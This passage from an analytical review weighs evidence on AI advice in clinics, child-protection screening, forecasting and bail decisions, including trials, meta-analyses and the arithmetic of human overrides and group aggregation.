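Penda's first version of AI Consult gave advice only when a clinician clicked a button. Clinicians used it in about 60% of visits and often ignored correct feedback. The second version ran automatically. Penda first tried having it check the notes when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had usually explained the plan to the patient, and it was awkward to take it back. The final version ran each time the clinician finished a section of the notes.

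The tool had little effect at first. Penda tracked how many visits ended with a red alert unresolved, and ran the tool silently for clinicians without access to see which alerts they would have received. In the first weeks, 35% to 40% of visits in both groups ended with an unresolved red alert, which meant that many clinicians with access were missing or dismissing the alerts.

Penda then made the system faster, had respected colleagues coach the others, and showed clinicians how they ranked on unresolved alerts. The share of visits left in red fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among those without it. The fall in treatment errors was 4.3% in the first month, which could be chance, and 12.7% after the changes, though the uncertainty ranges for the two periods overlap. Korom and colleagues credit much of the improvement to coaching, but Penda had also fixed technical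 problems, and clinicians had had more time to get used to the tool.

Poor delivery of alerts may have contributed to an infant's death in the first month. The infant came in with vomiting, fever and low oxygen, and AI Consult produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. Red alerts were not reliably visible at that stage, and nobody knows whether the clinician saw them.

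### Better decisions on paper

A second Penda study, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, June 2026), tested whether patients did better when clinicians used AI Consult. It randomised 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without the tool, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Experts judged the main outcome, which was treatment failure within 14 days.

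Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the group without it. After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, the researchers estimated that AI Consult lowered the odds of failure by 23%. The margin of error ran from a 45% fall to an 8% rise, so the result is compatible with a modest benefit or none. The adjustment matters because the trial randomised clinicians instead of patients, which left the two groups very unequal in size at some clinics. At one clinic, 329 patients saw a clinician with the tool and 24 saw one without it.

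Reviewers who read 2,000 of the notes did prefer those written with AI Consult. The odds that they considered the diagnosis appropriate were 74% higher, and the odds for the treatment plan were 71% higher. NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026), a press release from a research centre involved in the trial, leads with this finding. But when the trial checked specific actions, it found no clear improvement in prescribing antibiotics, avoiding needless malaria drugs, or diagnosing and treating high blood pressure. Some of these comparisons involved too few patients to rule out a useful effect, but they are a reason to doubt that better notes always meant better care.

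Clinicians also made limited use of the advice. A panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 92% of them as at least mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered their response unjustified in 716 cases. Clinicians ignored some or all of the advice in at least 521 of those 716 cases, even if all 195 cases of full compliance were mistakes. This looks much more like automation neglect than automation bias, although the researchers looked only at red alerts, and clinicians might be less critical of a reassuring green tick.

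Other factors may also explain why outcomes barely changed. Treatment rarely failed in either group, which left little room for improvement. The trial also began four days after the first study ended, at mostly the same clinics, so some clinicians in the comparison group may already have learned from AI Consult. And some benefits take longer than 14 days to appear. A clinical officer named Njeri told Michigan Public (2026) that AI Consult helped her catch a baby's heart defect that she would have missed on any other day. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis, but a child whose defect was missed might still look well two weeks later.

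### Does reliance on AI erode skill?

AI advice could also affect decisions that clinicians make without it. During a colonoscopy, a doctor moves a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI software can highlight suspicious areas on the screen. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, the evidence that AI helps is strongest for colonoscopy and breast screening. But a doctor who gets used to the highlights may search less carefully without them.

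In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) examined whether doctors got worse at unassisted colonoscopy after four centres in Poland began using AI in late 2021. The centres then did some procedures with AI and some without. The researchers compared unassisted procedures from the three months before the change with those from the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and in 22.4% of 648 patients after. The 6-point fall was statistically significant, and it remained after adjusting for factors such as patients' age and sex.

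A fall of that size would be serious if AI caused it, but the study had no comparison centres that went without AI during the same months. Other things could have changed that winter, such as the mix of patients. The centres also became busier, doing 1,382 procedures in the second period (734 of them with AI) compared with 795 in the first, and tired or hurried doctors may find fewer adenomas. Even with AI, the detection rate was 25.3%, below the earlier unassisted rate. Doctors' skills may have declined, with the software making up for about half of the loss, or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas or the doctors less time. The detection rates are consistent with either explanation.

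The study therefore makes loss of skill plausible but does not establish it. A better test would randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for several months, and then have all of them work without it.

At Penda, by contrast, clinicians seem to have learned to avoid some mistakes before the tool flagged them. Among clinicians with AI Consult, the share of visits in which at least one section of the notes produced a red alert on its first check fell from 45% to 35%, while it stayed between 45% and 50% among those without the tool. But clinicians may also have learned what to write to avoid an alert, and nobody later tested them without the tool.

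The timing of the advice might explain the difference. AI Consult checks a section after the clinician has written it, so the clinician still has to make a first attempt. Colonoscopy software highlights a growth while the doctor is still looking, so it takes over part of the search. No study has compared the two directly. If skill does decline, doctors will search less well when the software is down, and they will also be less able to notice what the AI misses when it is running.

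### A risk score for child protection teams

Child protection agencies in the United States receive far more reports than they can investigate. In a large Colorado county, teams of about five social workers meet each weekday morning to choose which families to visit, and they investigate about 30% of reports. Grimon and Mills tested a risk score there from November 2020 to March 2022. They randomly chose which families' scores the teams could see, and followed 4,681 children.

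The score ran from 1 to 20 and predicted how likely the agency was to place a child in foster care within two years. It relied mostly on the family's past contact with the agency and did not use race. It also left out the new allegation, which the team read aloud before looking up the score. Teams could ignore the score, but their notes show that they looked at it in at least 73% of cases.

Foster care is a risky label to train on, because it records the agency's own past decisions. To judge the results, the researchers instead used statewide hospital records to build an index of harm, which combined injuries with five other kinds of visit that can indicate abuse or neglect. With the score available, the index was 0.05 standard deviations lower (p = 0.046), and hospital visits for injuries fell by 21% (p = 0.068). The agency did not investigate more families overall.

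This is the best evidence that a risk score can make people safer in a public agency, but it is statistically fragile. The researchers specified the six kinds of hospital visit in advance, but not how to combine them. Visits of all six kinds decreased, though none of the decreases was significant on its own at the 5% level. One alternative way of counting gave p = 0.10.

The estimated benefit is also surprisingly large given how the score changed who got a visit. Families whom the teams chose not to investigate, about 70%, had a harm index 0.06 lower when the score was available. Because the trial assigned families at random, the score must have moved about 0.7 × 0.06 = 0.042 of potential harm per child into the investigated group. Total harm fell by 0.05, so the investigations would have had to prevent all that extra harm and slightly more. This is possible if the teams also got better at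 picking children whom a visit could help, as Grimon and Mills suggest. But both estimates have wide margins of error, and the true benefit may well be smaller.

### How the teams used the score

The teams did not investigate more children with high scores. They seem to have used the score as a prompt to think about the family's history. When it was available, their notes more often mentioned how the current situation related to the past, such as whether a concern was new. Investigators also found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited, up from 6%. The benefits came mostly in difficult cases, including those where the team had written that something was unclear. A tool that summarises a long file may free people to think about the allegation, although the notes give only indirect evidence of this.

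The researchers also estimated what would have happened if the algorithm alone had chosen the families. Even on assumptions that favoured the algorithm, the teams with the score did about as well as it or better, but the difference could be due to chance. This is encouraging but does not establish that teams and the algorithm do better together than either does alone.

Harm was initially higher among Black, Hispanic and low-income children and among girls. The gaps between these children and others were 50% to 80% smaller when teams had the score, but none of these reductions is statistically significant. An earlier version of the paper reported a highly significant result for the gaps combined, but Grimon and Mills have since traced that result to an error in how they used their statistical software.

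The score most clearly changed which families the teams investigated. Without it, Black children with below-average predicted risk were 60 percentage points more likely to face an investigation than other children at similar risk, but with it the rates were about the same. A low score may have led social workers to question an assumption about these families. The trial found no detectable rise in harm among the low-risk Black children. However, it included only 170 Black children in total, and some of the groups in this comparison had as few as 23, so the direction of the change in investigation rates is more believable than its size.

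### Wrong scores and racial gaps in Allegheny County

The Colorado tool is similar to an earlier one in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh. Staff there answer calls about possible abuse or neglect and see a score from 1 to 20 before deciding whether to recommend an investigation. For the highest scores, investigation is the default, and staff need a supervisor's approval to override it.

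In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga and colleagues studied a period when a technical fault gave some families the wrong score. Staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when rejecting it required a supervisor's approval. They had heard the caller's account and could look up the family's records, so they had some chance of noticing when a score did not fit.

This result is useful to weigh against experiments with planted errors, but it does not prove that staff recognised the mistakes. A worker who never looks at the score but judges each family reasonably well will also disagree with wrong scores more often than with right ones. However, De-Arteaga and colleagues found that staff's decisions changed after the county introduced the tool, so staff weren't just ignoring it. The safest conclusion is that they kept using their own information.

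*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) analysed four years of a county's child welfare decisions and interviewed staff. If the county had followed the algorithm alone, it would have investigated Black children at a rate 20 percentage points higher than white children. The gap in staff's actual decisions was 9 points. Staff said they looked at the whole situation and made allowances for what the algorithm couldn't take into account.

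This comparison with AI-alone decisions is evidence that human oversight corrects a biased algorithm, and people often cite it as such. But it can't show whether the tool reduced or amplified bias in the agency, because that depends on how large the gap would be without any tool. Grimon and Mills cite two before-and-after studies that found smaller racial gaps in child protection after agencies introduced algorithms, but other changes at the time could have contributed.

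A smaller gap in investigation rates is also not always fairer. An investigation can protect a child, but it can also frighten a family who did nothing wrong. Narrowing the gap was an improvement if staff spared Black families needless visits, but not if they left more Black children in danger. We can't tell which happened from investigation rates alone, so the hospital records in the Colorado trial are valuable even though the results by race are imprecise.

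### What the more successful deployments had in common

These studies differ in too many ways for a comparison to isolate the cause of success, but some patterns fit the experimental findings.

The advice had more effect when it reached people while they could still act on it. The best evidence comes from Penda, because the same clinics had earlier tried an optional version and struggled to get staff to use it. A breast screening study, ScreenTrustCAD, instead had two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score was above a set level, the case went to a joint discussion even when neither radiologist had flagged it. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that this did better than the usual two readers. The AI couldn't anchor the radiologists' first readings because they hadn't seen its result, although it could still influence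 the discussion afterwards.

It also seems to help when staff have information that the AI lacks. The Colorado teams knew what the new allegation was and that the score did not include it, so they were unlikely to count the same evidence twice when they combined the two. Radiologists did double count when they and the AI had looked at the same X-ray. The Colorado teams could still double count the family's history, which they could look up themselves. But separate information is not essential, because the AI helped in MASAI even though it and the radiologists looked at the same images. It may have helped mainly by directing their attention to the right mammograms.

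Feedback is the weakest part of most of these systems. Penda gave its clinicians plenty of feedback, but it measured how often they resolved the AI's alerts rather than how often they were right. That is a sensible target if nearly all the alerts are sound, as the panel's review suggests. If the model were biased, the same coaching would teach staff to copy its bias more reliably. In colonoscopy, a doctor learns from the laboratory whether a removed growth was an adenoma but usually hears nothing about growths left behind. Similarly, child protection teams may never find out what happened to a child whose family they did not visit.

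### Which results are about bias

Most of the headline results concern average accuracy or average harm, but each study also has some bearing on bias.

| Study | Average accuracy or harm | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| MASAI | Cancers found, interval cancers | Sensitivity by age and breast density |
| Korom and colleagues | Errors in notes, patients' recovery | Inappropriate medicines |
| Agweyu and colleagues | Treatment failure, quality of notes | Antibiotic and malaria prescribing, treatment failure by age and sex |
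| Grimon and Mills | Hospital visits linked to maltreatment | Gaps in harm and in investigations |
| Cheng and colleagues | Accuracy of staff's decisions | Racial gap compared with AI-alone |

Overusing antibiotics, which Korom and colleagues describe as a common problem in Kenyan healthcare, is a systematic bias even if it affects every group equally. Their raters found fewer inappropriate medicines with AI Consult, which suggests it reduced this kind of error. The later trial did not find better antibiotic prescribing, but that comparison covered only 315 patients with a fever. The trial also found no sign that the tool's effect on treatment failure differed by age or sex, but with fewer than 200 failures, it could have missed quite large differences.

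Of the five, only the Colorado trial measured gaps between social groups in both decisions and harm, with and without the advice, but it was far too small to measure them well. About ten Black children entered the trial each month, and at that rate it would take more than eight years to include 1,000. To get a convincing answer, several agencies would need to run the same trial together, including some that serve many more Black families.

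## Does AI advice improve forecasts and group judgment?

Most studies of AI advisers evaluate decision-makers individually, but institutions often combine several people's judgments, as when a committee votes or a firm averages its analysts' forecasts. Advice can make each member of a group more accurate but the group less accurate if it leads them all to make the same mistakes.

Forecasting is a convenient setting for studying the effects of AI advice. The outcome eventually becomes known, and a forecast of next month's exchange rate hardly affects the rate, so the selective labels problem doesn't arise.

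### A good assistant and an overconfident one

*AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024) reports the main experiment on people who forecast with a chatbot. In November 2023, 991 people recruited online predicted six numbers for the end of the year. These included the dollar-rouble exchange rate, the number of migrants who would reach Europe by sea in December, and the computing power of the bitcoin network (its "hash rate").

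The researchers randomly gave each person one of three assistants. The good one was GPT-4 Turbo, then a leading model, with instructions to reason like a superforecaster (someone with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments). The overconfident one was the same model with instructions to be too sure of itself and to neglect base rates (how often similar things have happened before). The control group got an older, much weaker model that was told not to forecast.

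The table shows the average error in each group, scaled so that the six questions are comparable.

| Average error (lower is better) | All six questions | Without the bitcoin question |
|---|---|---|
| Weak assistant | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Good assistant | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| Overconfident assistant | 0.64 | 0.47 |

On all six questions, the good assistant reduced error by 24% and the overconfident one by 28%, which was not a significant difference. This is surprising because when the researchers asked both assistants for forecasts directly, the overconfident one was further from the truth every time. For example, it overestimated migrant arrivals by 471%, compared with 20% for the good assistant.

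The bitcoin question may explain part of this result. Many participants seem to have confused the hash rate with the price of a bitcoin, which is a far smaller number. People with the overconfident assistant made this mistake less often, although its own forecast of the hash rate was no better than the good assistant's. Without that question, the good assistant reduced error by 41% and the overconfident one by 29%. Schoenegger and colleagues decided to exclude the question only after seeing the results, so this explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

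The overconfident assistant still helped on average. One reason may be that most people don't know whether the Dow Jones Transportation Average, another of the six questions, is nearer 1,500 or 15,000. The assistant's figure was 13% too high, but it was still very useful to someone who could otherwise be wrong by a factor of ten. A professional who follows the index every day would learn nothing from it and might be misled.

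The experiment also had no group without AI. It shows that a strong model helps more than a weak one that refuses to forecast, but not how much either helps compared with working alone.

Better and worse forecasters gained about equally. The assistants' benefits also didn't differ significantly between easy and hard questions, but only two questions counted as hard, the ones about bitcoin and migrants. Without the bitcoin question, the overconfident assistant helped significantly less on hard questions, though the migrant question was then the only hard one.

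Schoenegger and colleagues also looked at the median forecast in each group, a simple way to combine a crowd's opinions. Across all six questions, the group with the overconfident assistant had the lowest error, 0.41 compared with 0.55 for the control group. Without the bitcoin question, it had the highest error, 0.28 compared with 0.15 for the control group, even though its members were individually more accurate than the control group's. The group with the good assistant had an error of 0.11 on those five questions.

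The researchers concluded that there was no clear effect on crowds, which is fair because the result reverses when one question is removed. Their description of the method also leaves some doubt about whether they measured the crowd's accuracy, by scoring the median forecast, or the typical person's accuracy, by taking the median of individual errors.

### AI forecasters and the best human forecasters

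The models in that experiment are now far out of date. *Foresight Arena* (2026) recounts that in a live tournament in 2023, GPT-4 did not significantly beat a strategy of answering 50% to every question. The best AI forecasters now do about as well as the best human forecasters.

Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs tournaments that compare a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems. If an event happens, the score for that question is

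100 × ln(AI team's probability ÷ professionals' probability)

so zero is a tie and a negative score means the professionals did better. The AI team averaged −20.0 in the second quarter of 2025, which means it typically gave about 18% less probability than the professionals to what actually happened. It averaged −1.25 in spring 2026. In the summer round it averaged −0.26, according to *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), a gap of about 0.3% that could easily be chance. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system.

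In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported a similar result on the institute's own benchmark. Good Judgment, a company that employs superforecasters, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts dated from 2024 and came from people who worked mostly alone and rarely updated their forecasts. These are reasonable complaints about ForecastBench, but they apply less to the Metaculus results, because the professionals there made new forecasts each season and, in the spring round, could see and discuss each other's forecasts.

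Good Judgment also pointed out that one older model's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prediction-market prices it was shown. An AI that repeats the market price can be very accurate and still add nothing for an analyst who has already looked at the market, and the analyst may even count the price twice by treating the forecast as separate evidence.

These results cover fairly conventional questions with clear answers. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, accepts that AI equals or beats top forecasters on such questions, but lists conditional forecasts as an open problem, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. Institutions often need conditional forecasts to compare the likely effects of different policies.

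A good AI forecaster would now be more accurate than most officials, so they could probably gain more from AI advice than in 2023. It is much less clear how much they would gain in practice, because hardly anyone has run newer trials. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, an August 2026 survey of the field, cites only the 2023 experiment and a preliminary pilot study in its discussion of people who forecast with AI help. De Neufville (2026) says in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that top human forecasters already use AI to find information and supplement their analysis. He works with an AI forecasting company, but if he is right, some "human" scores in recent tournaments already reflect AI advice.

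### Why better individuals can make a worse group

A crowd's average is usually more accurate than most of its members because some people guess too high and others too low. This works less well if they tend to be wrong in the same direction. Suppose there are n forecasters whose errors average zero. Each person's error has variance v (the average squared error), and any two people's errors have correlation r. Then

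error variance of the group's average = v × (r + (1 − r)/n)

Adding people shrinks the second term but does nothing to the first, because an error that everyone shares doesn't cancel.

Ten forecasters with v = 1 and r = 0.2 have a group error variance of 0.28. Suppose they all consult the same model before forecasting. Each becomes more accurate, so v falls to 0.8, but their errors become more alike, so r rises to 0.6. The group's error variance nearly doubles, to 0.8 × (0.6 + 0.04), or about 0.51. Recruiting more people wouldn't fix this, because the error variance with advice can't fall below 0.48, however large the group.

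Whether advice does this depends on how good the model is and how much influence it gets. Given a model whose errors are unrelated to theirs, the same ten people could each move halfway towards its forecast and then average their answers. Or they could forecast without it and count the model as an eleventh member when they average.

| Error variance of the group's forecast | Model as accurate as one person (variance 1) | Much better model (variance 0.2) |
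|---|---|---|
| Ten people, no model | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Each moves halfway to the model, then they average | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| Ten people and the model average as equals | 0.24 | 0.23 |

When everyone moves halfway toward the model's forecast, it gets half the weight in the group's final forecast, however many people are in the group. For one person who is as accurate as the model, that weight is ideal and cuts their error variance from 1 to 0.5. But the ten people's average is already much more accurate than the model, so the group should give the model a weight of about 0.22. Each person can therefore weight the advice correctly for their own forecast, and the group's forecast can still depend on it too much.

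The group should give the much better model a weight of about 0.58, so moving halfway toward it is nearly ideal, and counting it as one of eleven equal members wastes most of its ability. An individual acting alone should give this model a weight of 0.83, so someone who moves only halfway is showing automation neglect, even though that lower weight is close to right for the group.

All of this assumes that the model's errors aren't consistently in one direction, because averaging can't remove a bias that everybody has copied. The overconfident assistant's forecasts were too high on all six questions. That could explain why its users individually forecast better than the control group, but their median forecast was worse once the bitcoin question was left out.

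### Do models and people make the same mistakes?

Letting staff consult different models may do little to protect an institution from shared errors. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, tested three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 resolved Metaculus questions and found that the correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77. At that correlation, averaging the forecasts of three equally accurate models removes only about 15% of the error variance, compared with 67% if their errors were independent.

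Spiro compares this with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between people in earlier research, but those people were answering other questions. Yes-or-no questions can also make forecasters look more alike than they are. Two people who answer 50% to everything will have perfectly correlated errors, even if neither is biased, because both miss every outcome by the same amount in the same direction. The models also did not search the web, and systems that look up different sources may differ more. The figure is good evidence that asking a second chatbot is a weak check on the first, but it probably overstates how many specific mistakes they share.

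Other research also suggests that variety among models matters more than their number. *Foresight Arena* reports that in 2024, the median forecast of twelve language models roughly matched a crowd of 925 people over three months. That was notable when single models forecast badly, but simply adding models is no longer a good way to improve forecasts. In the Metaculus summer round, a team of all 274 AI systems scored −12.1, far worse than the best ten. In *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025), three different models became more accurate after reviewing each other's forecasts, while copies of one model did not.

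It is harder to tell whether people are absorbing the models' errors. Spiro checked whether the crowd's forecasts on 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT came out in November 2022 then moved towards what the models would later predict. They did, but no more than one would expect from both moving towards the truth. This is only weak evidence that people aren't absorbing the errors, because the study had just a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, and its post-release forecasts start in February 2023, when few forecasters can have been relying on ChatGPT. The crowd's median forecast is also hard to shift if only a minority copy a model.

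Advice can even make people's errors less alike. In *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), an experiment on cancer diagnosis, people who had AI help during the task were more accurate than those who didn't, and their remaining errors overlapped less. Taking a majority vote also improved on individual answers more in the group with AI help. A likely reason is that unaided people tend to miss the same difficult cases. If the AI gets those cases right, it removes errors the group shared, and the remaining errors vary more from person to person. It is therefore reasonable to assume that r rises with advice when the model's errors are new to the group, but an institution should check this.

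### Doctors and models that answer separately

Groups can also use AI without anyone seeing its advice. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) simulated this with 40,762 diagnoses that physicians had entered on an online platform for 2,133 written cases. Each physician had given one diagnosis or a ranked list. The researchers then asked each of five language models for its five most likely diagnoses for each case. Neither the physicians nor the models had access to the other group's answers.

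To combine the answers, the researchers first matched different names for the same illness using a standard medical vocabulary. Each diagnosis then got a score from every list it appeared on:

score = weight of the source ÷ rank on its list

The diagnosis with the highest total ranked first. The researchers used a fifth of the cases to set the weights and the rest to test the results. Each model had its own weight, but all physicians shared one because many of them had diagnosed only a few cases.

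Suppose a physician with a weight of 1 lists pneumonia first and a pulmonary embolism second, and a model with a weight of 1.2 lists the embolism first and heart failure second. Pneumonia scores 1 and heart failure scores 0.6. The embolism gets 0.5 from the physician's list and 1.2 from the model's, so it ranks first with 1.7, although the physician thought pneumonia was more likely.

The five models together outperformed 85% of the physicians, but adding physicians to the models still improved the results. Groups of several physicians and several models did best. Adding one of the two best models to a group of physicians helped more than adding another physician. Even the worst model, which was less accurate than the average physician, usually helped a little.

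A less accurate physician can improve a more accurate model's list of diagnoses because the two miss different cases. The models left the correct diagnosis off their lists in 34% to 54% of cases, depending on the model, and an individual physician had listed it in 30% to 38% of those. For the best model, this means a physician would supply the missing diagnosis in at least 10% of all cases. Physicians left out the correct diagnosis in 49% of cases, and the models listed it in 31% to 51% of those. The last comparison somewhat favors the models, because they always gave five diagnoses and a physician could give as few as one.

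This is strong evidence that people and models have complementary knowledge, at least for the models of early 2024. Newer models miss fewer diagnoses, so physicians would have less to add, though this study doesn't show how much less. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* cautions that the cases were written summaries, not patients, and that the effect on ethnic, social or gender bias needs further research. Combining their diagnoses could reduce such bias if physicians and models were unfair to different groups, but not if both underdiagnosed the same group.

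The study also didn't test what happens when physicians see the models' answers before giving their own. It therefore shows that combining separate answers works well, but not that it works better than giving physicians the models' answers as advice.

### Judging first or seeing the advice first

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) made that comparison directly in *Beyond AI advice*. In their alternative to advice, a "hybrid confirmation tree", a person and an AI judge a case separately, and if they agree, that answer stands. If they disagree, a second person, who hasn't seen the AI's answer either, breaks the tie. This always gives the same result as a majority vote among two people and the AI, but the second person only has to judge the disputed cases.

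If each person is right with probability h, the AI is right with probability a, and their errors are independent, then

accuracy = h × a + h × (1 − a) × h + (1 − h) × a × h

The first term covers cases where the first person and the AI are both right. In the second and third, only one of them is right, and the tiebreaker agrees with the one who is right. With people who are right 70% of the time and an AI that is right 80% of the time, the tree gets 82.6% of cases right, more than a person or the AI does alone.

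Berger and colleagues tested the tree on ten existing datasets with over 41,000 human decisions, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfake videos and predicting who would be rearrested. They simulated the tree by combining the answers of people who had worked without AI, and compared its accuracy with that of people who saw the AI's advice. The tree was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and by 4.45 points overall.

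The advantage came from how each method settled disagreements.

| When the person and the AI disagreed | Share of all cases | Correct with advice | Correct with a tiebreaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI was right | 21% | 34% | 71% |
| AI was wrong | 13% | 80% | 47% |

People who saw the advice mostly stuck to their own answers, whether the AI was right or wrong. The tiebreaker had no earlier answer to defend and sided with the AI much more often. Siding with the AI more often gained about 7.8 points where the AI was right and lost about 4.3 where it was wrong. The net gain of 3.5 points accounts for most of the overall difference. If the AIs had been wrong more often, the tree could have lost.

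The tree's advantage therefore came from advised people giving a fairly good AI too little weight. The tree was worse than they were at rejecting the AI's mistakes, although one might expect a method that keeps judgments independent to protect against bad advice. The comparison could come out differently for people who already follow AI advice closely, like the CV screeners who copied a biased recommender.

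The comparison also somewhat favors the tree, which used a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset, while the advised person worked alone. Some of the gain may come from the extra opinion rather than the order of the steps. A cleaner test would give both methods the same number of people. It would compare two advised people, with a rule for settling their disagreements, against two unadvised people plus the AI.

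The method also depends on people being reasonably good at the task. In one dataset, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time and the AI 87%. At rates like these, the formula gives the tree an accuracy of only about 69%, because a tiebreaker who is nearly guessing will often reject the AI's correct answers. When the AI explained its advice, people did better than the tree in some versions of this task. With a gap that wide, it is also unclear whether a person should be deciding at all.

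Writing down an answer before seeing the AI's preserves independence only if the institution counts that first answer, as the breast screening study ScreenTrustCAD did with its radiologists' first readings. If only the revised answer counts, people can still cling to their first answer or abandon it once they see the AI's. In the deepfake and rearrest datasets, people answered first and could then revise their answers, and the tree still did better.

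None of the ten datasets involves forecasting world events, so the case for using the same order in forecasting rests on the arithmetic and on analogy with these other tasks. A team of analysts could easily test it on their own questions. They would record their forecasts before and after consulting the AI, and later compare the accuracy of the average revised forecast with that of a weighted average of the original forecasts and the AI's. They could also use the original forecasts to work out how much weight to give the AI's, which they can't do if everyone consults the AI before writing anything down.

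## When is it better to delegate a case than to advise the person deciding it?

If officials with AI advice are still less accurate than the AI alone, their institution might do better to delegate some cases to the AI and assign the rest to people who work without it. The better arrangement depends on how well officials judge when to override the AI, and on what the institution wants from them besides accuracy.

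### Who is better alone

The best-known evidence on average results is *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024). The researchers pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, all of which measured people alone, AI alone and people with AI. Because the experiments used different scales, the researchers converted each result to Hedges' g, the difference between two averages measured in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

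People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64, margin of error 0.53 to 0.74), but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, margin of error −0.39 to −0.07). Both results can hold because a person usually had the final say, and someone who follows a more accurate AI only some of the time will usually do better than they would alone but worse than the AI.

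The result depended heavily on who was better at the task:

| Who did better alone | People with AI, compared with the better of the two | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| People | g = 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| AI | g = −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

Two tasks from one of the pooled studies show the pattern. The AI was right 73% of the time on both. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI. People classifying pictures of birds were right 81% alone and 90% with the AI.

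Suppose each case had two possible answers, people's errors were unrelated to the AI's, and people changed their minds only when they disagreed with it. To reach 69% accuracy on the hotel reviews, they must have settled about 60% of those disagreements correctly, fewer than the 69% they would have got right by always siding with the AI. Under the same assumptions, they settled about 86% of disagreements correctly on the birds, compared with 61% if they had always trusted themselves.

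Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI. That is plausible, but the tasks may also differ in how easily people can check the AI's answer. They can check it against a bird's markings, while a fake review may give them very little to check it against.

The average of −0.23 is a poor guide to any particular office because the results varied far more than chance would explain. It is probably also slightly too low, because the combination of human and AI was compared with whichever scored higher alone. When those two scores are close, the higher one tends to be the luckier one, which makes the combination look worse than it is. This can't explain the large losses where the AI was clearly better. Results were more promising when people used AI to create something, such as text or images, but bail, diagnosis and hiring are mostly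 choices between fixed options, for which the average was −0.27.

These experiments are now old. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. Their October 2026 release covers 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35, from −0.52 to −0.18).

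The second figure rests on only 171 results, because few experiments tested the AI alone. The researchers also checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage of the automated process. But an almost entirely different set of studies showed the same pattern, which makes the original finding more believable. As AI outperforms people at more tasks, combining the two will reduce accuracy in more decisions.

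### The arithmetic of overrides

For yes-or-no decisions, a simple formula shows when an official's discretion improves on the AI. Suppose the AI's recommendation stands unless the official overrides it, and let q be the share of overridden recommendations that were wrong. Overriding a wrong recommendation removes an error, and overriding a right one adds an error, so

change in error rate = override rate × (1 − q) − override rate × q = override rate × (1 − 2q)

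Discretion therefore improves on the AI deciding alone only if q is above a half. An official whose q is a half or less can still decide better with the advice than without it.

Take a model that is wrong in 20 of every 100 cases and an official who overrides it in 30:

| q | Errors removed | Errors added | Final error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (overrides at random) | 6 | 24 | 38% |
| 0.4 | 12 | 18 | 26% |
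| 0.5 | 15 | 15 | 20% |
| 0.6 | 18 | 12 | 14% |

The result in the last row is harder to achieve than it looks, because the official has to catch 18 of the model's 20 errors. Once an official has corrected all of a model's mistakes, every further override adds an error. So anyone who overrides a model more than twice as often as it is wrong will always raise the error rate. If the model above were wrong in only 5% of cases and the official still overrode it in 30%, the final error rate would be at least 25%, even if the official caught every mistake.

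The threshold moves away from a half when one kind of error is worse than the other. Suppose a court considers needless detention ℓ times as bad as releasing someone who then misbehaves. Overriding a recommendation to release is then worthwhile only if q is above ℓ ÷ (1 + ℓ), and overriding a recommendation to detain is worthwhile only if q is above 1 ÷ (1 + ℓ). If ℓ = 2, a judge should be two-thirds sure that the algorithm is wrong before detaining someone against its advice, but only one-third sure before releasing someone against it.

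### Judges who overrode a bail algorithm

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies overrides in the bail courts of a large mid-Atlantic city. Between October 2016 and March 2020, 62 judges there decided 37,855 cases in which they were shown a risk score and a recommendation. They overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain, or 18% overall.

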